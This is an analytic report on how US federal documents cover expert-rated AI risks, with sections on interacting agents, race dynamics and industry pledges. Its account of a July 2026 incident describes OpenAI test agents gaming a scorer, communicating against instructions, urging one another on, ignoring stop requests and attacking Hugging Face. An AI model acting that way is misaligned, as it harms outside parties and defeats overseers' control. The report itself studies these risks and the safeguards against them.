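Of the 24 risks, 18 had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. These risks overlap, and MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports the researchers' warning against adding the figures up. For example, a single AI-assisted attack with a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a chance of exactly 10%, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 1 − 0.9<sup>18</sup>,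 or about 85%, but that calculation ignores the overlap.

Five risks stayed above 10% even with pragmatic mitigations. Dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm were at 12% each, and inequality and power centralisation were at 11% each.

### Coverage beside concern

The experts considered developers of general-purpose AI, governments, regulators and standards bodies highly responsible for addressing most of the risks. By that judgment, government documents are a reasonable place to look for a response.

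The next table compares the ratings with the share of federal documents that mention each risk. The paper plots many of its ratings in charts, and where its text gives only a limit for a rating, the table gives that limit. The last column comes from a separate question, in which all the experts, whatever their expertise, could choose up to three risks that concerned them most. If every expert had chosen three and the choices had been spread evenly, 12.5% of experts would have chosen each risk.

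| Risk | Federal breadth | Experts who claimed expertise | Chance of catastrophe with mitigations | Picked as a top concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI welfare and rights | 0.0% | 48 | not comparable | outside top five |
| Multi-agent risks | 1.3% | 109 | 5–10% | outside top five |
| Devaluation of human effort | 2.3% | 51 | 5–10% | outside top five |
| Power centralisation | 3.1% | 80 | 11% | 23.5% |
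| Inequality and job quality | 5.3% | 66 | 11% | outside top five |
| Environmental harm | 5.6% | 34 | 12% | outside top five |
| AI systems with conflicting goals | 5.6% | 125 | 9% | outside top five |
| Pollution of the information ecosystem | 6.0% | 112 | 5–10% | 21.6% |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 9.4% | 127 | 5–10% | outside top five |
| Competitive dynamics | 36.7% | 68 | 7% | outside top five |

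#### Low coverage, high concern

Power centralisation is the clearest mismatch. Few federal documents mention it, yet it ranks fourth for expected severity, as rated by specialists, and second among the top concerns of the whole panel. One expert called it "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the companies that build AI are often the best placed to profit from it, and their gains help them stay ahead.

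Inequality and environmental harm are also rated high but get little coverage. They and power centralisation are three of the five risks that stay above 10% with mitigations, and all three are among the eight risks that federal documents mention least. This overlap is suggestive but could be chance, because five risks picked at random from the 24 would include at least three of those eight about 19% of the time.

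The case for environmental harm is weaker than it looks from the 12% figure. PPC Land, a trade news site, reports an estimated 17% chance of catastrophe under business as usual, about the same as for competitive dynamics. But the 12% and 17% estimates both come from at most 34 self-described experts on AI's environmental effects, who may well worry more about those effects than others do. When the whole panel chose its top concerns, environmental harm wasn't among the top five.

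Information pollution shows the opposite pattern. It tied for fourth place among top concerns, with 21.6%, but isn't among the five risks with the highest expected severity. The paper suggests two reasons for such differences, which are that people may worry more about risks outside their own field and that the severity scale may miss some of what concerns them. (PPC Land lists false information among the top concerns instead, and fraud in place of weapons and cyberattacks. The paper's own text is the better source, but anyone quoting these shares should check the underlying data, which are public.)

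AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with human ones also belong in this group. The experts put the chance of catastrophe at about 17% without new measures and 9% with them. A reader looking only for the usual neglected risks would miss this gap.

#### High coverage, high concern

The panel rated competitive dynamics among the most severe risks, and it is also among the risks mentioned most in federal documents, so attention and concern roughly match. The panel estimated that pragmatic mitigations would cut its chance of catastrophe by about ten percentage points, to 7%, one of the largest falls in the study. The experts may think a race is fairly easy to restrain, or the fall may be large because the initial estimate was higher. Saeri and colleagues say they can't distinguish between these explanations with their study design.

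The rating for competitive dynamics is hard to compare with the others because a race does much of its damage by making other risks worse. In Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, Peter Slattery, one of the study's authors, describes it as "an instrumental risk that creates other risks". If a rushed release leads to a cyberattack, one expert might count the damage under competitive dynamics, another under weapons and cyberattacks, and a third under both.

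#### Low coverage, less concern

Multi-agent risks, the devaluation of human effort and the loss of human agency get little coverage, but they are not among the five most severe risks, the five top concerns, or the five risks that experts gave more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 with mitigations. Their thin coverage is therefore less clearly at odds with expert opinion. Even with mitigations, though, the experts gave each of them at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, which would be alarming in most other fields.

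The five-year horizon may also lower the ratings of some of these risks. A bioweapon could kill a million people in a month, but a society might take decades to lose its regard for human skill or hand its decisions to machines. The researchers chose five years so that experts could draw on visible trends, and they admit that their thresholds are easier to picture for security risks than for gradual social change. Laws often stay in force much longer than five years, so a legislature could reasonably care about a slow harm that scores very low on this scale.

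On the panel, 109 people claimed expertise in multi-agent risks, compared with 84 in weapons and cyberattacks. A lack of experts therefore doesn't explain why so few federal documents mention multi-agent risks, though the study counted anyone who said they had relevant knowledge as an expert.

#### AI welfare

The low ratings for AI welfare don't show that experts consider it unimportant. All ten areas of harm concern people, property, institutions or the environment, so an expert who thought AI systems might suffer had no column for that suffering. Experts were told to use the human rights column and adjust it for AI systems, which many found difficult, and several said their ratings reflected confusion about the question. For this reason, Saeri and colleagues left AI welfare out of their main charts of severity, vulnerability and responsibility, and they warn readers not to treat the low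 ratings as a verdict.

The question about top concerns doesn't use the severity scale, so it is a slightly better guide. AI welfare didn't make the top five either, but the question covered only harm by 2030. Someone who expects AI systems to start mattering morally in 2040 would have had no reason to choose it.

### Are the probabilities believable?

The thresholds for catastrophe are very uneven. A million deaths or a loss of $100 billion counts as a catastrophe, which treats each death as equivalent to a loss of $100,000. The researchers raised the financial threshold from $10 billion after a pilot test because some AI risks may already cause more than $10 billion in damage each year, but they concede that the thresholds for different harms may still not be equivalent.

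A low financial threshold probably favours economic risks, which affects the comparison with coverage. According to PPC Land, one expert pointed out that if 200 graphic designers who each earned $50,000 lost a year's work, the damage would exceed $1 million, even if everyone else benefited. By the same reckoning, two million such workers would lose $100 billion, which would count as a catastrophe. That would be a serious recession for the people affected, but most readers don't picture that when they hear that experts fear a catastrophe from inequality.

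This objection applies less to power centralisation, because the experts also picked it as a top concern when they didn't have to use the scale. Inequality and environmental harm lack that support.

The experts' baseline for comparison is also unclear. One asked whether the survey meant the total harm from AI-assisted decisions or only the harm beyond what would happen without AI. A hospital AI system that overlooks some patients, but fewer than the doctors it replaced, would be harmful under the first reading and beneficial under the second.

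Vasco Grilo raised a related doubt in response to *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), Slattery's forum announcement of the study. He wondered how much the probabilities would change if the questions covered all sources of risk instead of just AI. If they would barely change, he suggested, AI may not have increased the risks, but only become associated with them because people now use it for nearly everything. The study can't settle this because it didn't collect estimates of how likely the same catastrophes would be without AI. The objection is stronger for fraud or inequality, which existed long before AI, than for AI systems that pursue their own goals.

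The panel may be too pessimistic overall. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk are probably more worried than other AI researchers, and in long-range forecasting, subject experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled general forecasters do. Saeri and colleagues say their results are broadly consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", but by that loose standard, forecasts of 2% and 18% would be consistent. Estimates from forecasting tournaments for the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 range from 0.01% to 0.35%, but the definitions differ too much for a direct comparison, since one tournament counted an event as a catastrophe only if it caused 800 million deaths.

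If the experts overstated every risk by the same factor, power centralisation would still rank near the top, and the comparison with coverage would still hold. The low financial threshold is a bigger problem because it affects some risks more than others, which can change their order.

### How independent is the panel?

The panel's ratings are not an independent check on the audits, because the panel rated the risks in the MIT taxonomy and the study's core team includes the three researchers who co-wrote all the MIT-based audits. The severity scale draws partly on work by Simon Mylius, a researcher in the same MIT group and a co-author of the study. Rokas Gipiškis, lead author of the broadest framework in the MIT repository, is also a co-author.

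A shared taxonomy can distort both the expert ratings and the document counts. The taxonomy defines power centralisation to include the unfair distribution of AI's benefits and "increased societal inequality", but inequality also has its own subdomain. An expert worried mainly about inequality could have rated both risks highly. Federal documents on inequality might count only towards the inequality subdomain, which would make power centralisation look more neglected than it is.

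The panel's membership also limits its findings. About 79% of the experts whose region is recorded came from North America or Europe, and only nine worked for companies that build the most advanced AI. Still, the risks the panel rated most severe included competitive dynamics, one of the best-covered risks in federal documents, but not multi-agent risks, the taxonomy's newest category. This suggests that the panel didn't simply repeat the audits' findings.

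Surveys by other organisations would be a better test, but earlier ones mostly covered AI as a whole, and few compared one AI risk with another. General surveys can help show whether the panel's probabilities are too high, but not whether power centralisation deserves more attention than fraud, for example.

Two expert surveys from 2025 asked narrower questions. Good Ancestors, an Australian organisation, asked whether Australian law is adequate, and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy asked about research priorities. Neither question measures how much harm a risk would do. A country's law may be inadequate for a fairly minor risk, and a grave risk may be a poor research priority if scientists already understand it well. The Delphi study has a co-author from each organisation, so neither is entirely separate from the MIT group.

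According to MIT Sloan, the MIT group's next study will examine public documents from AI developers and other large companies to see whether their responses are in proportion to the experts' concern. That would extend the comparison from governments to companies, but it would still depend on this panel's ratings. The panel also wasn't asked which measures would work or what they would cost, so a risk that it rated highly but few laws address may be one that nobody yet knows how to reduce.

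## Are risks from interacting AI systems neglected, or only new?

Only nine of 684 US federal documents mention multi-agent risks, partly because the category is new. MIT's version of it draws on a report from 2025. Researchers and governments have since begun to pay attention, but binding rules and routine tests still mostly deal with one AI system at a time. In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing joined an attack on another company.

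### How interacting systems fail

An AI agent is a system that can plan and act over many steps with little supervision. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways a group of agents can fail.

| Failure | The agents' goals | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | The same | They fail to work together. | Two self-driving cars follow different rules for giving way. |
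| Conflict | Different, but partly compatible | They miss an outcome that would help at least one of them and hurt none. | Agents that share a lake catch all the fish. |
| Collusion | Often competing | They cooperate when people need them to compete or work separately. | Pricing programs keep petrol expensive. |

"Collusion" describes what the agents do here, since it is often hard to say whether a program intends anything.

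The petrol example comes from Germany, where petrol stations began to adopt price-setting algorithms widely in 2017. An investigation that Hammond and colleagues cite found that adoption raised profit margins by 28% in markets with two competitors. The lake example comes from a simulation in which 15 language models managed shared resources. Even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases.

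Hammond and colleagues tested miscoordination by training two copies of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on different driving conventions. One learned to move right for an emergency vehicle, as in the United States, and the other to move left, as in India. A third model described each road scene to both, and each then chose an action. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations (77.5%), while models without this training failed in two (5%).

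Neither specialised model was faulty. Each would probably have passed a driving test in its own country, but they failed because they shared a road. The experiment was small, and the researchers built the clash into it, so it shows that such failures can happen but not how common they are.

Miscoordination may also become rarer as models get better at communicating. Hammond and colleagues are less hopeful about conflict and collusion, because more capable agents may be better at pursuing goals that clash with what people want.

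They list seven factors that can lead to these failures:

- **Information asymmetries:** one agent knows something that another doesn't, and may gain by hiding it.
- **Network effects:** a small change in one agent or connection alters the behaviour of the whole group.
- **Selection pressures:** training or competition rewards bad behaviour, such as deception.
- **Destabilising dynamics:** agents react to one another in a feedback loop.
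- **Weak commitment and trust:** agents can't make promises that others can rely on.
- **Emergent agency:** a group acquires abilities or goals that none of its members has alone.
- **Multi-agent security:** attackers gain new openings, such as a harmful instruction that spreads from agent to agent.

### What a test of one system can miss

An error that is tolerable in one system can grow as work passes through several. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles. After each rewrite, they checked how many of ten factual questions about each article the model could still answer correctly. The share fell from about 96% at the start to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. Each rewrite lost on average only about 6% of the remaining correct answers, which a developer who tested a single rewrite might have found acceptable.

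Agents may also get around their safeguards by working together, with each contributing a step that looks harmless by itself. If thousands of agents run on the same few models, one flaw can make them all fail at once. Testing a single copy might reveal the flaw, but not how many agents would fail together.

Developers attack their own models before release to look for weaknesses, but Hammond and colleagues say they usually simulate attacks by a malicious human user, not another AI agent. Testing agents from different companies together is harder still, because competitors would have to coordinate and might reveal commercial secrets. Hammond and colleagues suggest governments could help, for example through their AI safety institutes.

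### Is the category too new to judge?

The dates partly support the "only new" explanation. All five risk frameworks that include multi-agent risks date from 2024 or 2025, although most frameworks from those years still omit them. The federal documents span about six years, with at most about one year after Hammond and colleagues' report. A single total for the period can't show whether mentions increased towards the end.

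Hammond and colleagues give two other reasons for the lack of attention. When they wrote, groups of advanced agents were rare and often used in highly controlled settings such as automated warehouses. Researchers also hadn't worked out how to make even one agent safe. Both were fair reasons to give multi-agent risks lower priority, but the first is weakening as companies deploy more agents.

The danger is much older than the category. In 2011, two simple pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other and drove the price of a biology textbook up to $24 million. Financial markets have automatic "circuit breakers" that halt trading when prices move too sharply. AGORA excludes general securities regulation, so its documents probably contain little about finance, a field with some of the longest experience of controlling interacting programs.

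These rules are a reason to doubt the low count, but they cover only a small part of the problem. A circuit breaker on a stock exchange does nothing to stop two companies' purchasing agents from exploiting each other, or a harmful instruction from spreading through AI office assistants.

### Rules and guidance for agents

Lawmakers drafted the EU's AI Act, proposed in 2021 and in force since August 2024, before agents were in wide use. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act assumes that a system has clear boundaries when it goes into use, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each company involved has a clear role. Agents fit all three assumptions poorly. Most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but many may fall outside its "high-risk" class, to which most of its duties apply. The EU has also delayed the high-risk duties until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the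 type of system.

Gardhouse and colleagues organise their analysis around performance, misuse, privacy, equity and oversight, with no separate heading for interaction among agents. They do discuss a "many hands" problem, but it concerns the various companies that develop and deploy an agent. Noam Kolt, a co-author, had discussed the governance of agents with Hammond and colleagues, so they probably left interaction out to limit the paper's scope. Even so, the paper covers how EU law treats a failure between two agents in less depth than it covers privacy or misuse.

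The Australian government has paid for guidance on exactly this subject. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, cover only failures that arise between agents. They divide deployments into three tiers by how much common governance the agents share:

| Tier | Who sets the rules | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation controls every agent. | An insurer's agents process claims together. |
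| Federated governance | Several organisations agree on shared rules. | Companies send their agents to a common marketplace. |
| Open environments | Nobody has central authority. | Agents meet strangers' agents on the public internet. |

An organisation has less control at each step. The insurer can shut down its whole claims system, but a company in the marketplace can withdraw only its own agents. On the open internet, a company may not even know who runs the agent it is dealing with. Reid and colleagues say that some failures are beyond any single organisation's control.

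Their report is guidance, not law. It makes no policy recommendations, and the government says publishing it doesn't commit Australia to any action. Many of its controls depend on things that are still missing or immature, such as standards for identifying agents and methods for evaluating several agents together, so standards bodies still have much work to do.

Hammond and colleagues point to US legislation requiring human oversight of decisions about nuclear strategy. A human in charge might stop two countries' military AI systems from escalating a crisis, so the legislation is relevant to risks from interacting systems, but only in one extreme case.

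General liability law could apply more broadly, but two questions need to be resolved. The first is who, if anyone, should pay when an agent causes harm that neither its developer nor its user intended or could reasonably have expected. The second is how to divide responsibility when several agents contribute to the harm. Courts can already apply joint and several liability, which lets a victim claim the full amount from any responsible party. Hammond and colleagues think this could help, but only once courts know who is responsible for each agent.

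### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents, intending them to work in isolation from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the research organisation METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate. These agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

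The incident began with tasks that may have had no solution. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of the ones agents discussed on their improvised message board. When agents couldn't solve them, they looked for a way to trick the automatic scorer.

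One agent posted a request for help, and others answered. Soon some agents were searching for information, some were running experiments and some were giving out assignments. METR estimates that a single coordinating agent sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Other agents recruited those with little of their computing budget left, pressing them to run experiments that might ruin their own tasks but would provide useful information to the rest. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work, mainly as a search for clues about the scorer.

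Most of the agents already had the answer they needed, but they kept working to disguise how they had got it. This didn't help them cheat, because OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how they got the answer.

METR thinks the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even given a long time. It adds that some of the coordination may have distracted the agents more than it helped them. Agents interfered with one another and sometimes ignored requests to stop.

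Testing agents separately would have given an incomplete picture. In one exchange, an agent preparing to run code on Hugging Face's systems noted in its reasoning that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent went ahead. A test of the first agent alone might have recorded only the pause. Some agents refused to take part, but more than 90% of the 533 that METR counted as active on the board during the attack joined in, at least briefly.

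In Hammond and colleagues' terms, this was mostly collusion, because the agents cooperated when OpenAI needed them to work separately. OpenAI names four patterns of behaviour that contributed. Cheating and persistence at seemingly impossible tasks can occur in a single agent, while unauthorised communication and adopting one another's goals require at least two agents.

#### Would ordinary safeguards have been enough?

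OpenAI's findings also partly support the view that multi-agent risks don't need separate treatment. The company says its current system for monitoring agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It also found that a model's tendency to break into outside systems can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and software that customers get. If the company is right, close supervision of each agent might have prevented the attack without any theory of how groups of agents behave.

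OpenAI made these estimates after the event, and METR didn't check them. They also depend on one company controlling every agent and being able to read its reasoning. The Australian report calls this "singular governance", the tier with the most control, and the safeguards still failed. Two companies whose agents meet on the open internet would have much less control, because neither could normally read the reasoning of the other's agent or switch it off.

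METR's account also has limits. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They relied heavily on AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. OpenAI set the scope and could remove non-public information from the published report. The investigators did not examine how the behaviour arose in training or whether OpenAI's planned remedies would work. According to The Decoder, METR had called in July, shortly before this investigation began, for independent investigations covering root causes, planned remedies and collusion between copies of a model.

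### What changed at OpenAI

OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem earlier. Its technical report on the incident dates the first message between agents to 12 May, and an internal team saw some of this activity later that month. On 27 June, staff investigating an alert linked it to a test in which agents were using an improvised message board, but advised that the test did not need to be stopped. In early July the company took the affected service offline and rebuilt it, which erased the messages as a side effect. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents had a new message board by the next day.

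Staff had therefore seen agents communicating, but the leaders responsible for the response didn't understand what it meant. They dealt with the familiar problems of security flaws and stolen access. Perhaps a recognised category for unauthorised communication between agents would have led someone to escalate it sooner.

OpenAI has since strengthened the isolation of its test systems and temporarily paused some training. It now requires monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company is also writing clearer rules on who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it.

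Most of these measures would be useful even if agents never interacted. The main exception is a set of training exercises, still in development, to teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. OpenAI also built a new evaluation after the attack, but it only measures how often a model breaks into systems outside its task. It doesn't measure how groups of agents form or how one agent persuades another.

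OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official tool because this makes them faster, and it believes the improvised communication began as a side effect. The more severe cases, such as sharing data with other agents, became more common during one training run that contributed to the model behind most of the attack. A company that trains agents to collaborate has a particular reason to test what they do when they aren't supposed to collaborate, so the newness of the risk excuses OpenAI less than it would a legislature.

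### Funding, research and remaining neglect

Researchers now study multi-agent risks, and they have some funding. The Cooperative AI Foundation published a report by Hammond and colleagues, whose 44 authors include people at Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Hammond and colleagues list the foundation, the US National Science Foundation and ARIA, a British research agency, as examples of funders.

The field is still small, though. Hammond and colleagues found few studies of collusion among advanced agents and even fewer on how to prevent it. The warnings also come from overlapping groups of people, so they are weaker evidence of wide concern than they may seem. Atoosa Kasirzadeh co-wrote both the report by Hammond and colleagues and the criticism by Hacker and colleagues that the EU's AI Act overlooks interactions, and Alexander Saeri of the MIT group commented on drafts of the Australian report.

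Research at a realistic scale is also expensive. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 of computing credits from OpenAI to analyse this one incident. Few universities could pay that, and an outside researcher would need a company's permission to see the transcripts.

Testing seems further behind than research. *Bench-2-CoP* found no questions on collusion or poor coordination between AI systems in six popular benchmarks. Specialised tests such as the shared-lake simulation exist, but Hammond and colleagues said in 2025 that developers still built and tested their systems in isolation. The Hugging Face attack gives developers a strong reason to change this, but it is too early to tell whether they will.

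The most serious neglect is probably in rules for agents that belong to different organisations. Governments have had little time to write them, but time alone may not be enough, because companies benefit more from some safeguards than from others. Hammond and colleagues expect companies to build the protocols that let agents communicate, which make their products more useful, but to underinvest in shared monitoring and incident reporting. A company that reports a failure between its agent and a competitor's bears the embarrassment, while much of the benefit goes to everyone else.

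## Are competitive pressures neglected, or discussed without being restrained?

US federal documents on AI often discuss competition but seldom describe measures to restrain it. None of the main pledges and agreements of 2026 sets a binding limit on how fast companies may develop AI. Some of the federal documents may discuss competition as a race that makes AI more dangerous, while others may discuss it only as a race the United States should win.

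### How a race can lower safety

Suppose two companies are about to release similar AI systems. The first to release will earn 80 and the other 20, but if they release together, each will earn 50. Safety work costs 5 and takes time, so a company that cuts it while its rival doesn't will release first. Each company that cuts safety work also adds 25 percentage points to the chance of a disaster that destroys both companies' earnings. The table shows what each can expect on average.

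| | B keeps safety work | B cuts safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps safety work | A 45, B 45 | A 10, B 60 |
| A cuts safety work | A 60, B 10 | A 25, B 25 |

If B keeps its safety work, A expects 45 if it keeps its own and 60 if it cuts (80 × 0.75). If B cuts, A expects 10 if it keeps its own (20 × 0.75 − 5) and 25 if it cuts (50 × 0.5). Cutting gains A 15 either way, and the same is true for B. Both therefore cut, and each expects 25 instead of the 45 it would expect if both kept their safety work.

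The numbers in this example are invented, but *To regulate or not* (2019) uses a similar set-up, in which developers that follow safety procedures incur a cost and move more slowly. A disaster in that model harms only the developer that skipped the procedures, whereas here it harms both companies, so part of the harm from each company's haste falls on the other.

Fairly simple changes reverse the result. A company would do better to keep its safety work if it expected to pay more than 15 in damages for cutting it. Liability is less useful against the worst disasters, because a bankrupt company can't pay. The danger itself would also deter both companies from cutting if each cut added more than about 44 percentage points to the risk.

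Repeated competition can have the same effect. Suppose the companies compete again with every new model until a disaster ends the game, and that if either cuts safety work, both cut it from then on. Restraint is then stable if each company values the next round at least a third as much as the current one. At exactly a third, the two options are equal: restraint is worth 45 + 15 + 5 + …, or 67.5, and cutting is worth 60 now plus an expected 7.5 later, also 67.5. But this works only if each company can see whether the other has cut safety work. It also fails if a company expects the next model to settle the race, because that company has no later rounds to lose by cutting.

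*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that competition does not always reduce safety, because liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can change the outcome. In more detailed models, the outcome also depends on the level of hazard. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that continuously choose their speed and lose all future profits if disaster strikes. When the hazard is low, racing is stable but a lasting joint slowdown is not. At intermediate levels, both are stable, so a firm's choice may depend on what it expects its rival to do.

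In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms that face a high risk relative to their profits want to stop only if their rivals stop. If they can't monitor one another well, each may hold out, hoping the other will stop first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that racing will encourage secrecy, so a race could make monitoring harder.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people playing a simplified race game responded to their opponent's previous choice, and those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. This suggests that the company in second or third place may need the most scrutiny, although the players didn't face the lawyers, customers and colleagues that an AI executive does.

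### What one company's restraint could achieve

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies racing from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. It starts by assuming that each company devotes half its computing power to making AI more capable, and that the race takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. Some of these illustrative figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

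Delay reduces the danger in this model because safety research continues in the meantime. A company will accept another month's delay only if it lowers the cumulative hazard (the monthly risks added together) by at least

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

Here N is the number of companies (3), r is the monthly cost of waiting (0.25%), κ is how strongly the commercial prize depends on arriving early (0.075), and π is the prize's share of the industry's value (0.5). The total is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%. The first part is three times r because each company counts only a third of the hazard it adds. The second part reflects what a company would lose to its rivals by waiting. If one rule bound all three companies, none would lose anything to the others, and a reduction of 0.25% would be enough.

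| Scenario | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One company slows to the best common pace | 0.06%, and 35% for each rival | differs by company | 57% |
| One rule for all, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| One rule for all, with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

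A company that slowed down alone would achieve only 27% of the risk reduction that a common rule could. But the best common rule in the model comes close to a ban on capability research, so the 12-month version is a more realistic comparison.

Gan chose κ to make the companies race at the assumed speed, so the model isn't evidence of how strong real competition is. If the starting risk is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule still lowers it to about 4%, but a racing company's threshold for accepting delay falls from 33 times the threshold under the common rule to about 7 times. The benefit of delay also depends on what safety researchers learn from it. If they learned nothing, slowing down would only prolong exposure to dangerous systems, and even a common rule would not slow the companies.

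### Do federal documents warn of a race or want to win one?

Competitive dynamics appears in 251 of the 684 federal documents (37%) but in only 21% of the risk frameworks in the 2026 edition of the MIT repository (12% in the 2024 edition). The two audits may be counting different things. Risk frameworks include competition because their authors consider it dangerous, but a federal document may mention it because the government wants to win.

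Under Hung and colleagues' scoring guide, a document counts only if it addresses the risk itself, so documents that only call for American leadership should be excluded. But the language model apparently misapplied this rule when scoring governance failure, and it could have made a similar mistake here by counting any talk of competing with China. Hung and colleagues don't report how many of the 251 documents treat the race as a danger, so it remains a hypothesis that most favor winning it.

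Indirect evidence from US legislation suggests that competitive pressures are neglected. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* examines 147 AI-related laws and provisions that Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025, most of them from annual defence acts. Fewer mention a risk or harm than propose strategies such as government support or new institutions, which may mean that Congress cares more about harnessing AI than about its downsides. The most common risk concepts are security, reliability and safety. A race between developers isn't among them, though AGORA may have no tag for one.

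The analysis quotes nine of these laws, and none of the excerpts describes a race as a danger. One orders the Department of Defense to streamline how it sets requirements, partly to "reduce the time to deliver needed capabilities to warfighters". Another, from an act with "Competition" in its title, allows testbeds where researchers can look for vulnerabilities in AI systems. Nine excerpts are a tiny sample, and the Observatory chose them to illustrate other points. The MIT project's model may not have counted any of the nine among the 251.

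AGORA also includes the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which the Emerging Technology Observatory (2025) describes as a deregulatory strategy to spur innovation and build more data centres. Such a plan is meant to speed up AI development.

Someone could settle the question by reading the documents, which can be looked up in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's online viewer. A random sample of 50 of the 251 would be enough to estimate what share warn of a race, to within about 12 percentage points. The 41 documents with concrete measures would be a good place to start, because some of those measures may be subsidies for getting ahead if the model misapplied the category.

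### What companies have promised and done

In February 2026, Anthropic revised its safety policy to remove a pledge to pause development. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that describes every company and country as under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The signatories, who include OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for a slowdown, but did not call for an immediate one. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, added that he would like companies to start designing these tools without waiting for the government.

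In *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Berkowitz (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a plan in September for slowing the development of advanced AI, and that on 12 September the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. In *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, Huamani and Chan (2026) point out that the companies could in theory slow their own models at any time. They list competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and President Trump's opposition as obstacles to a joint effort. Anthropic and OpenAI were also preparing to go public, though OpenAI said it would not do so in 2026 while it continued its safety work.

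Some companies have paused work voluntarily. OpenAI temporarily halted some training after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic later delayed training without such an incident, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company would delay pretraining, the most expensive stage of development, for its next flagship model by at least six weeks, until January. He wanted stronger safeguards first. Dozens of engineers had already moved from expanding the models' capabilities to safety, monitoring and similar work, and more than 100 other employees were doing the same.

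Anthropic had sold shares to the public only eleven days earlier, raising $81.3 billion, so commercial pressure doesn't rule out restraint. But smaller research projects continue, and the six-week delay is very short compared with the 51 extra months that Gan's best common rule would provide.

Amodei considers voluntary measures insufficient and wants a federal law. He proposes that companies assess risks before each training run and each release, that regulators be able to block a dangerous model, and that independent assessors work inside the companies with the same access as employees. UA.News also mentions "speed limits" among his principles. OpenAI's leaders replied within hours by proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. The two companies therefore agree that some limit is needed but not yet on what it should restrict.

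### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to have internal controls on its models, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. As Gan notes, the accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and doesn't address the speed of development.

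According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies have since agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. Their board committees should also meet by the January date. These deadlines make it easier to see whether a company has kept its word, but they cover safety checks rather than the pace of AI development.

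Better checks could still reduce the danger. In Gan's model, raising the share of computing power that every company devotes to safety from 5% to 25% lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 54%. The chance doesn't fall further partly because the companies respond to the lower risk by racing faster, increasing capability research from 50% to 75% of their computing power. With the same safety effort under a common rule, the chance would be about 4%. Gan models the audits only as extra safety effort, so these results don't show whether a good auditor would catch a problem that a company had missed.

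### Competition law and the number of companies

An agreement among the companies themselves may conflict with competition law. If rivals agree to hold back better products, they may look like a cartel restricting output, even if their motive is safety. Gan cites a law firm's warning that the accord's regular meetings to set standards may already raise antitrust concerns.

Antitrust law doesn't rule out all coordination between companies. US Department of Justice guidance applies a "rule of reason" to qualifying joint ventures and standards work, weighing their benefits against the harm to competition. Gan thinks it is reasonable to distinguish standards for safety and research pace from agreements on prices or output, but doesn't claim that an exemption would be harmless. A law that set the pace for every company would probably avoid much of this difficulty, because the companies wouldn't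 need to make an agreement with each other.

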